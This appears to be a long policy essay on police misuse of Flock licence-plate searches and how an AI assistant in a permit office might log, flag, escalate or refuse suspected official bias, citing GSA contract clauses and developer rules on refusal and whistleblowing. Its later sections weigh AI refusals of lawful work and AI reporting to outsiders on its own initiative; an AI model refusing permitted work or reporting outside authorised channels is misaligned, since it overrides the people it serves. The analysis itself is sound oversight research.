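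In December 2025 Flock replaced free-text search reasons with a compulsory drop-down list of offence types. This prevented entries such as "hehehe" and made the log easier to sort. The ACLU objects that the list shows officers which answers are acceptable, whether or not they are true. Even before the change, officers sometimes gave plausible reasons for improper searches. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted labelling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office.

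The next safeguard was requiring a case number for each search. Departments have been able to require one since July 2025, and Flock's chief executive announced in August that the company will make it compulsory by the end of 2026 (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). Officers can skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag every such search for review. According to The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse*, it was unclear how the new rules would stop an officer from lying about the reason for a search.

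A case number is better than a stated reason because someone can check it against a file, but checking takes staff time. The Institute for Justice (2026) says its Norfolk lawsuit showed that understaffed auditors cannot review the records effectively. Software could do much of the checking by looking for the plate in the case file, but it would need access to both the plate-search and case-file systems.

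Flock also made it harder for agencies to check how outside officers use their cameras. When officers search another agency's cameras, that agency receives a log of the searches. In December 2025 Flock removed officers' names, plates and typed reasons from these shared logs. The company said in an email quoted by van Pelt that it wanted to protect active investigations and officers' safety. The officer's own department still has the full record, but the agency that owns the cameras can no longer tell whether 50 outside searches came from one officer looking for one car or from 50 officers working on different cases.

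The company's concern is reasonable, because a log with plates in it could reveal whom the police are investigating. A consistent code for each officer and each plate would hide their identities while still showing repeated searches. Some public versions of the log have already used codes for officers.

### Searches on someone else's account

A log entry identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may have run the search. In Savannah, Georgia, auditors found 983 searches for 97 plates on one police officer's account. She told investigators that her husband, an agent of the federal immigration agency ICE, had made most of them, according to International Business Times UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*. Savannah does not share its Flock data with ICE. Investigators found that 788 of the searches concerned South Carolina, and that most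 of the car owners in those searches were Hispanic.

The husband said every name he searched was an ICE target. Investigators did not find that the officer had broken the state's licence-plate law, but the department fired her for giving him access. From the log alone, it would have looked as if a city police officer had an unusual interest in drivers from South Carolina. Investigators needed interviews to establish who was searching and why.

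In Indianapolis, prosecutors allege that an officer used a superior's laptop to track his ex-wife, with more than 1,000 improper searches in all, according to WOWO's *Five Indianapolis police officers charged in alleged misuse of Flock camera*. In Louisville, Kentucky, a detective shared a login with a federal drug agent against city policy. Some officers ask a colleague to run searches for them. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, resigned after running 10 unauthorised searches for a co-worker who had no access.

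Former staff may also still have working accounts. State investigators in Georgia say a man used the Effingham County sheriff's system more than 60 times in three weeks after leaving the office (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*). This is one of the easier problems to fix, because a department can check active accounts against its current staff list every day and close those of people who have left or are suspended.

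In August 2026 Flock began requiring a second proof of identity at login. This should stop someone who has only a stolen password, but it will do less if the account holder helps. Grouping searches by plate remains useful in either case, because the plate is the same whichever account the officer uses.

### The supervisor and the lockout

Audit Assistance sends its flags to an administrator in the police department, who decides what to do about them. In some towns the administrator is the police chief. The chief of Braselton, Georgia, searched for his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, and a tool that sent him flags about those searches would have achieved very little. The ex-girlfriend told the Post she didn't feel safe complaining to the agency he led. He was facing charges of stalking and misuse when he died in April 2026.

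Officers who investigate misuse can also be misusing the system themselves. A Milwaukee detective's own alleged misuse came to light after he was assigned to investigate another officer for the same thing.

Boston 25 News reported in November that Lynn, Massachusetts, had restricted its Flock camera system to lieutenants and above after an audit led to one resignation and two disciplinary cases (*Lynn police officer resigns following investigation into Flock camera system*, 2026). This leaves fewer people to watch, but high rank doesn't guarantee proper use. In October, prosecutors in Ohio charged a Sharonville police lieutenant over 29 searches for someone he knew, according to WVXU's *Sharonville Police officer charged with felony for misusing Flock* (2026).

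Flock's August announcement also promised a lockout, which is a kind of refusal. The system would suspend a user whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator has reviewed that activity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that day that the lockout was still under consideration, and the announcement gives no start date. A lockout could limit the harm during a review, but if the suspended user is also the administrator, someone outside the department has to do the review. Langley has said he hopes mayors and city managers will press for regular audits or outside supervision.

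### Who found the misuse

Audit Assistance has had some success. In August 2026 the sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with uncovering three former deputies accused of tracking people they had relationships with. The Savannah Police Department said it had identified six employees through the programme, including the officer who gave her husband access. State investigators later arrested four of the others. But many cases were discovered in other ways.

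| Place | Reported misuse | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Bibb County, Georgia | Three deputies allegedly tracked people they were involved with | Audit Assistance, according to the sheriff |
| Sharonville, Ohio | 29 searches for an acquaintance | The lieutenant came forward after a department audit flagged his searches |
| Pinellas County, Florida | About 300 searches for a woman a deputy allegedly wanted to date | Reporters noticed unusual patterns in the log |
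| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands of searches for a deputy's ex-fiancée over several years | A reporter's inquiry |
| Stow, Massachusetts | An officer allegedly tracked a former partner who said she had changed her identity to escape him | The victim used Have I Been Flocked? |
| Charlotte, North Carolina | One improper search | State investigators were working on another case |

Sometimes several people help uncover misuse. The Indianapolis police chief said the department discovered the misuse there after one officer reported himself, and that an audit then revealed thousands of searches. According to Indiana Public Media's *Five Indianapolis police officers charged for misusing Flock cameras* (2026), the prosecutor credited the Post with starting "a lot of this", but the chief said the department was already investigating when the newspaper called.

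The Institute for Justice listed 197 incidents in early September 2026 and 279 by mid-October. About 30 of the 197 were errors, such as a camera misreading a plate, and others involved agencies that shared data improperly, so the list is not a count of officers who misused the system. The 40% increase also doesn't show how fast misuse grew, because many of the newly reported searches were months or years old and more departments and reporters were looking for them.

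### The unknown detection rate

Flock argues that misuse is rare and that its logs make it easier to catch. Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (2026) notes that officers have misused other police databases too, and that the permanent logs often helped identify those who misused Flock. The point about logs is fair, since an officer who instead follows an ex-wife in an unmarked car may leave no record.

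The ACLU replies that arrests do not show what share of misuse the tool detects, which could be 95% or 5%. The Post's investigation in August counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused or charged over licence-plate searches. If 50 were 95% of the officers who misused the systems, the total would be about 53, and if 50 were 5%, it would be 1,000. Only about a third of Flock's agencies had turned on Audit Assistance by August, so many of the cases found in other ways don't show that the tool failed.

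Routine spot checks can miss a lot. In Carrollton, Texas, police reviewed a random sample of about 1% of searches each month from July to September 2026, including 60 of the 6,015 in September. They reported no problems, according to the Dallas Observer's *Carrollton police officer placed on leave amid Flock audit*. In November the city put an officer on leave in connection with an audit that began after residents complained, but it hasn't said what the officer did.

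The clean samples did not show that misuse was absent. If 30 of the 6,015 searches in a month were improper, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them only

1 − (1 − 30/6,015)^60 ≈ 26%

of the time. Even three clean months, with about 180 searches reviewed, are consistent at the usual 95% confidence level with an improper share as high as 1.7%, or about 100 searches a month. This assumes that reviewers recognise an improper search when they see one, which is doubtful if they read only the stated reason.

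An outside body could measure the tool's detection rate by planting test cases. It would register cars to itself and have cooperating officers search for them in ways that resemble known misuse, without telling the administrators who receive the flags. Nobody's private movements would be exposed. Suppose the body runs 100 tests, the tool flags 60, and administrators properly investigate 45 of those. The tool's detection rate is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points, but the department's is 45%. A better algorithm would not make administrators investigate the flags they ignore. These tests, however, measure detection only for the kinds of misuse the testers think of.

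The other way is an independent random sample of officers, including those the tool has not flagged. Suppose 10,000 officers use the system, the tool flags 100, and investigators confirm misuse by 60 of them. Reviewers then choose 500 of the 9,900 unflagged officers at random, examine all their searches, and find 5 who misused the system. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 99 missed officers overall. The tool has therefore caught about

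60 / (60 + 99) ≈ 38%.

With only 5 cases in the sample, the uncertainty range is wide, from about 21% to 65%, but it would still exclude both of the ACLU's hypothetical figures.

The reviewers would need access to case files and vehicle registrations, and the power to interview officers. They should ask officers whether they made the searches recorded under their accounts, because a shared login may otherwise go unnoticed. This is expensive, so a sensible programme would test frequently with planted cases and review a large random sample perhaps once a year. The random sample may reveal kinds of misuse that the testers can add to the next round of planted cases.

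## Logging, flagging, escalating and refusing compared

Detecting abuse achieves little if the official learns from the assistant's response how to avoid the next detection. The assistant can log a deviation, flag it to the official, escalate it to someone else or refuse to help. These responses differ mainly in how much the official learns from them and how much evidence remains after the official reacts.

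### Logging

Most officials know a log exists, but they can't tell whether anyone has read it or what the reader was looking for. An official who keeps using the system therefore gets no signal to slow down, and the entries accumulate for later comparison.

The comparison can detect less when the office keeps its log for a shorter time. The permit official who denies critics at 28% instead of 20% typically reaches three standard deviations after about 27 months. If the office deletes each record after a year, the official's typical score never rises above two, however long the abuse goes on. The office could delete drafts and prompts early and keep one short row per decision, with the date, the type of application, the outcome and the names of those who assigned and approved it. These rows would be enough for pooling and for raising a flag, and they would hold less private information. But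 they wouldn't support much of an investigation, because the prompts may contain the evidence of motive and an inspector needs the original documents to expose a false entry.

The log also has to be out of the official's reach, for example in an archive elsewhere that receives a copy every night. If the files are too sensitive to copy, the office can send a hash instead, a short code computed from the whole log. Changing an entry afterwards would change the code, so an outside body that holds the hashes doesn't need to see applicants' files to prove that somebody altered the log. But it can't restore the original entry from a hash.

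### Contracts that require deletion

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the AI vendor does not keep prompts and answers after the assistant has responded. Offices have good reasons to want this, since prompts contain applicants' personal details and a vendor can't leak data it does not hold. But if someone in the office alters the log, the vendor cannot supply the original or review a year of requests for signs of misuse.

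Such a contract binds only the vendor, so the office may still keep its own log. The simplest way is to route every request through a server that logs it before passing it to the model.

The US federal government's standard terms don't require zero retention, but they also require deletion. A new clause for large language model contracts from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, took effect on October 19, 2026. When a contract ends, the vendor must permanently delete government data, including caches and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises contractors to settle any conflict with record-retention rules in advance. This is essential for a monitor, because if the permit office had a two-year contract and left its log with the vendor, the vendor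 would delete the log about three months before the official's typical score reached three standard deviations.

The clause does help with logging in other ways. If the model works in several steps, such as searching for documents and then drafting, the vendor must provide an audit trail that summarises the steps the system records, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. An inspector could use the trail to reconstruct how the assistant handled a file. The vendor must also support exports in standard formats, so an office can save its data before the contract ends. However, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that metadata and logs are no longer among the outputs that count as government data. An agency that wants the vendor's logs should therefore ask for them in the contract.

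The vendor has to preserve evidence for 90 days after an incident that affects government data. That is a security rule, so an official who uses an authorised account to draft unfair refusals probably wouldn't trigger it.

### Flagging the deviation to the official

A flag to the official can correct an honest mistake within days. For example, the official may have misread the rule on balconies, and many critics happen to want balconies. An official who never intended to treat critics worse may look again at the next few files.

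A deliberate abuser learns from the same message that the monitor compares critics with other applicants and which decisions it counts, and can infer from the message's timing roughly where the flag threshold lies. The official may also start rewriting notes.

Afterwards, denials may fall by the same amount for both kinds of official. Suppose that in an ordinary year the official denies 28 of 100 applications from critics, approves 68 and leaves 4 undecided.

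| | Denied | Approved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flag | 28 | 68 | 4 |
| After the flag, if the official corrects a mistake | 20 | 76 | 4 |
| After the flag, if the official delays critics instead | 20 | 68 | 12 |

Denials return to the baseline in both cases, but only the official who corrected a mistake grants more permits. The overseer should therefore check both whether denials fall and whether approvals rise.

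Luck can also make a flag look effective. When the monitor flags a biased official under the yearly test, that official will typically have had about 34 denials that year, because the test picks out years with unusually many denials. The next year the count will probably drop to about 28 even if the official ignores the flag.

An office can keep much of the benefit by sending every official a yearly summary of their own decisions, whether or not anything looks unusual. A careless official could spot the problem, and an abusive one couldn't tell from receiving the summary that the monitor had flagged them. The summary would still help an official who wants to keep count of their decisions, though they could do that without it.

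### Escalating

If the assistant escalates the flag instead, the official doesn't find out until the recipient acts. Until then, the official has no new reason to change anything, so later decisions stay comparable with earlier ones, and an inspector can copy the files before anyone rewrites them. Banking law forbids tipping off a customer for the same reason.

The abuse continues while the inquiry stays secret. At the rate in the permit example, about two more critics are wrongly refused permits during a three-month inquiry. The office can later reconsider an application for a roof terrace, but a café that closed for lack of a permit may never reopen. If the harm is serious or hard to reverse, the inspector should intervene sooner and accept that some evidence may disappear.

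The recipient also needs time to review each flag. Suppose a proper review takes two weeks. In the earlier example with ten biased officials and 1,000 honest ones, the monitor raises about five flags a year at three standard deviations, and one inspector can review them in ten weeks. At two standard deviations it raises about 39, which would take the inspector 78 weeks. The inspector would have to skim the flags or ignore some, and the extra sensitivity would mostly be wasted.

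Making reviewers independent is harder than giving them enough time. The police chief of Braselton, who tracked his ex-girlfriend, would have received the flags about his own searches. An inspector whom the mayor can dismiss may be almost as ineffective when the mayor is punishing critics. A partial remedy is to forward a flag automatically to a second body, such as a city council committee, if the first reviewer has not recorded a decision within, say, 60 days. An inspector could still close a flag after a superficial review, so the second body should also see a sample of closed flags.

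### Refusing

Refusal is immediate and obvious. It also shows the official which request the assistant objected to, so the official can reword it, as some police officers did when Flock's filter blocked the reasons they gave for their searches.

How much a refusal achieves depends on who else can do the work. If a denial letter takes 15 minutes to write by hand, the official would spend seven hours a year writing all 28 denials without the assistant, which is unlikely to stop anyone with a grudge. Refusal is a bigger obstacle when a task depends on volume. The DOGE staff who used ChatGPT to choose humanities grants to cut proposed about 1,400 cuts, and a person spending 15 minutes on each grant would need 350 hours to assess that many. But another chatbot could have done the work just as quickly.

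A refusal based on statistics would also block many proper decisions. Of the biased official's 28 denials, 20 are justified, and the assistant can't tell from the totals which ones. If it refused to draft any of the 28, about seven in ten of its refusals would block a correct decision. For an honest official flagged by bad luck, all of them would. Flock's promised lockout has less of this problem, because a suspended officer only loses access to a database for a few days, and no applicant with a valid claim to a permit loses anything.

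Refusals also push officials to leave the system, because in the earlier cost model they lose less by leaving once the assistant no longer helps them. They may then continue the abuse in a private chatbot account.

After a refusal, the request itself remains as evidence if the office logs it. This can be valuable if the official has typed something like "find me a reason to turn this one down, she's been in the paper again". The case for refusing is strongest when the request states an unlawful motive, because the assistant doesn't have to infer one from a pattern. When a pattern is merely suspicious, a hold is better. The assistant drafts and records the denial, but a second official has to approve it before it takes effect.

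### The US government's draft ban on refusals

In March 2026, the GSA proposed to restrict vendors' ability to build refusals into AI systems for the government. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the proposal followed a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War (the Pentagon). Anthropic had objected, among other terms, to one that let the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The president and the department designated the company a supply chain risk, and the GSA removed it from its contract programmes.

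GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The draft did not define "discretionary policies", but the phrase presumably meant rules that the vendor had chosen rather than rules required by law.

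The ban did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A vendor might therefore have had to remove a filter that blocked certain requests, but could have kept any tendency to refuse that the model had learned. The parties to an individual order could also agree to revise the section containing the ban. An agency could presumably have arranged for its assistant to refuse some requests, because those refusals would have followed the agency's policy and not the vendor's. The ban did not cover logging or escalation.

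The GSA dropped both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful" licence from its revised draft of June 17, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract. The GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and neither Legal 500's account nor FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* mentions such a ban. The clause is a "class deviation", so it applies now but still has to go through formal rulemaking with public comment, and its terms could change again.

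Vendors still have reasons to avoid refusals. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service. The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft required it to show a performance problem. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, thinks the clause leaves a little room for an official to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor", but less than earlier drafts did.

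A vendor must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's safety guardrails. The notice would warn an agency that wants the guardrails, but it gives no protection if the agency asked for the change, because it goes to the customer rather than to an outside watchdog.

The clause could also affect flags, because the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what this meant. If an assistant remarks, unprompted, that an official seems to be refusing more applications from a minority, that might conceivably count as such content. An agency can avoid the ambiguity by listing the monitor among the functions it orders, so that nobody can call its flags unsolicited.

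All this applies to purchases through the GSA. A city that buys its assistant directly has to negotiate its own terms.

### What developers allow their models to do

The companies that build the models also set rules for refusing and reporting. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It permits Claude to raise concerns in the conversation, suggest alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. Claude should be open about declining and must not quietly deliver worse work, but it doesn't always have to give its reasons. It should also tell users what it can't help with, so they can seek help elsewhere. An abusive official would therefore learn of a refusal immediately, but might not learn the reason for it.

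Reporting to outsiders is more restricted. Anthropic accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe misconduct without permission after exhausting other options. For now, it wants Claude to rule this out, because Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no arrangements for dealing with such reports. The constitution does allow Claude to report a certain kind of concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to do so tells it to.

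OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, takes a similar position. The versions published in late 2025 forbid a model from deciding on its own to act as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. The models are supposed to follow legitimate instructions from the organisation that deploys them, so an office could presumably still tell its assistant to send certain flags to an inspector.

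An office that buys one of these models can't expect it to contact an inspector on its own. The office has to set up the channel, name the recipient and specify what the assistant should send. Using ordinary statistical software to read the log and compare decisions would be safer still, because the flags would not depend on a language model's judgment and changing the model would not affect them.

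### The case for AI systems that report to oversight bodies

Some legal scholars think governments should require more than this. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue that AI will strengthen the US executive branch at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it. They reason that the people who carry out a president's orders today may refuse illegal ones because the law protects them from punishment for refusing, a later administration may prosecute them for obeying, and they have moral commitments of their own. In the scholars' view, an AI system has none of these reasons to refuse, and its makers can be expected to optimise it for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

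They also argue that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. AI systems won't speak up by default, because their makers will design them to protect government secrets, and officials who realise this may give them the most controversial work. The systems may also act too fast for a court to stop them.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could be designed to report to Congress automatically in appropriate cases, send real-time updates to designated committees or comply with subpoenas. They also ask, less ambitiously, whether other AI systems could audit it without revealing sensitive information. They pose these as research questions and do not say which cases would be appropriate or how a committee should handle the reports.

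Their prediction about obedience is partly open to doubt, since under Anthropic's constitution Claude should refuse some orders. But the draft ban on refusals suggests that a government may push vendors toward such obedience, and a company's own rules are easier to change than a statute.

The article points to related research on "law-following AI", systems designed to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. This idea is harder to apply to patterned abuse, because a system that checks each order separately would find nothing wrong with a single refused permit, and one that compares many decisions would find only statistical grounds for suspicion.

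Reporting every such suspicion to Congress would not work well. If 100,000 federal officials made decisions like those in the permit office, a monitor with three false alarms per 1,000 honest officials each year would send about 300 mistaken reports a year. An inspector general could sort them first, and the committee could receive the totals, the confirmed cases and any flags the inspector left unresolved. But O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such watchdogs can stay independent while the Supreme Court moves towards giving the president fuller control of the executive branch. If they can't, sending Congress a copy of each flag from the start becomes more attractive despite the false alarms.

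### Objections to monitoring officials

A flag can ruin an honest official's reputation. Even at the higher threshold, about three of the five flags in the earlier example are wrong, and colleagues may remember the accusation longer than the correction. This is a good reason to keep names confidential until someone has reviewed the files, but a weaker reason to have no monitor, because honest people also face accusations through complaints and rumours, often with less evidence and no known error rate.

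Officials may also become timid. An inspector who worries about the count might pass an unsafe kitchen because the owner is a well-known critic. Few honest officials need to worry, since only about 11 in 1,000 would reach 30 denials in a year, two short of the threshold. But people don't always judge odds well, and officials who handle the most difficult files have more reason for concern if the baseline ignores difficulty. The overseer can look for this new kind of unequal treatment by checking whether approvals of weak applications from critics rise after the monitor starts.

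The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. A log of everything officials type would help an inspector find abuse, but it would equally help an abusive superior find the clerk who talks to journalists. The comparison can also be misused. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could enforce a president's preferences at every level of decision-making. Leaders could use a monitor for this by changing one setting. If they made their own supporters the target group, they would receive a flag whenever an official turned down too many of them. An outside body should therefore choose the groups and record every comparison anyone runs.

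The monitor also needs to know who the critics are. A government list of critics, or of applicants by ethnicity, is dangerous even if it is meant to protect them, because a hostile official could use it to select victims. The outside body could hold the list instead. The office would send its decisions to that body, which would match them with names from public sources, such as speakers at council meetings, and return only what an investigation requires. The assistant that officials use every day would never see the list. This protects applicants better, but honest mistakes would take longer to correct.

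Finally, a strong argument against refusals is that voters elect mayors and presidents, but not the software or the company that made it. If a vendor's private policy stops an elected government from doing something lawful, the vendor has in effect overruled the voters. O'Keefe and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about how much AI a government should use, acknowledge that more obedient systems could make government more responsive to voters.

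The objection is much weaker against logging and escalation, which leave the decision in force. The assistant can escalate to a court or an elected body, such as the council, and the legislature can set the rules. Elected officials also have no mandate to punish critics by refusing them permits. A statute specifying when the assistant should refuse would answer much of the objection to refusals as well, but few legislatures could write one that let the assistant identify a biased denial from the denial's text.

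### The four responses against an official who adapts

| Response | Dilution over time | Off-system decisions | False entries | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Works if the office keeps several years of decisions | Finds gaps only if someone else lists the cases | Preserves the entry for later reconciliation | Works if the log records who assigned and approved each file |
| Flag to the official | Warns the official to slow down | Can remind a careless official to record decisions, but may drive an abuser away | Corrects mistakes, but shows an abuser which entries matter | May reach only the clerk, who may not be responsible |
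| Escalation | Works on pooled totals without alerting the official | Needs an outside list or a witness | Works if the recipient has a second record | Works if the monitor groups decisions by supervisor and the recipient is outside that supervisor's control |
| Refusal | Rarely applies, because each request looks normal | Has no effect there, and makes leaving cheaper | Easy to avoid with a false reason | Staff or another tool can write the letter |

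Escalation does best in the table, but it depends on everything in the logging row. Refusal does worst, although the table doesn't cover officials who openly state an unlawful reason.

### A graduated response in the permit office

An office could combine the responses so that each step tells the official only as much as necessary.

1. The assistant logs every decision and sends a copy to an archive outside the office, where software runs the gap test and the reconciliation.
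2. Every official receives the same kind of yearly summary.
3. When the CUSUM chart reaches its alarm level, here 6.35, the monitor escalates the flag to an outside inspector without telling the official.
4. The inspector secures the files. A second official then decides 80 of the refused applications from critics again, along with 80 refused applications from other people, without seeing the names or the first decision.
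5. If the second official would have approved clearly more of the critics' applications, the inspector shows the first official the figures and asks for an explanation. In the meantime, someone else has to approve that official's denials of critics.
6. The assistant refuses outright only if the official's instructions state an unlawful reason.

The official who denies critics 28% of the time would reach the alarm level after about 290 decisions, or nearly three years. By then, about 23 of the 80 refusals of critics would be wrongful. If the second official disagreed with 10% of proper refusals and 80% of wrongful ones (both figures are invented), they would disagree with about 24 of the 80 refusals of critics, compared with 8 of the 80 refusals of other people.

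If the inspector proceeded only when the gap was at least 8, the review would confirm more than 95% of officials like this one and wrongly confirm about 2% of the honest officials whom the chart had flagged by chance. The chart produces three such flags a year among 1,000 honest officials, so the inspector would confront an honest one about once in 14 years. The review also corrects some faults in the baseline. For example, if critics lose more often because they own old houses in the conservation area, the second official will refuse those applications too.

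At half an hour per file, checking the 160 files takes two weeks. With three false alarms a year and perhaps three or four correct ones, one inspector could check the files for a year's alarms in about 13 weeks. If the whole inquiry takes three months, two more critics will lose permits unfairly, and the inspector can reopen about 25 cases in all.

A flag to the official at the same point could easily have produced a worse result. The official might have started delaying critics instead of denying them. Denials would then have returned to 20%, and a chart of denials alone would probably have shown nothing unusual.

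An official who spreads the abuse more thinly can do more damage before the alarm goes off. The earlier ceiling of just under 30 wrongful denials applied to a chart with 12 false alarms a year among 1,000 honest officials. The ceiling grows with the square root of the time between false alarms, so reducing them to three a year doubles it to just under 60. An office that finds this too high could lower the alarm level and hire another inspector to handle the extra flags.

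Step 4 works against false entries only if the second official sees the original documents. Otherwise, a refusal would look justified if the first official had wrongly recorded a zoning conflict. Removing names doesn't always hide who applied, because in a small town an address may be enough to identify them. If the head of a team uses clerks, the chart must also track the team's total, and the alarm level has to rise slightly to allow for the extra test.

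The scheme does little for a single critic who loses one permit, since one denial never brings the chart near its alarm level. That person still needs a way to complain, and the inspector needs the log to check the complaint. The scheme also fails if the inspector shares the official's hostility or answers to someone who does. A second recipient of the flags, such as the council committee, could then ask why a flag has led to nothing, unless its members are the ones who want the critics punished.
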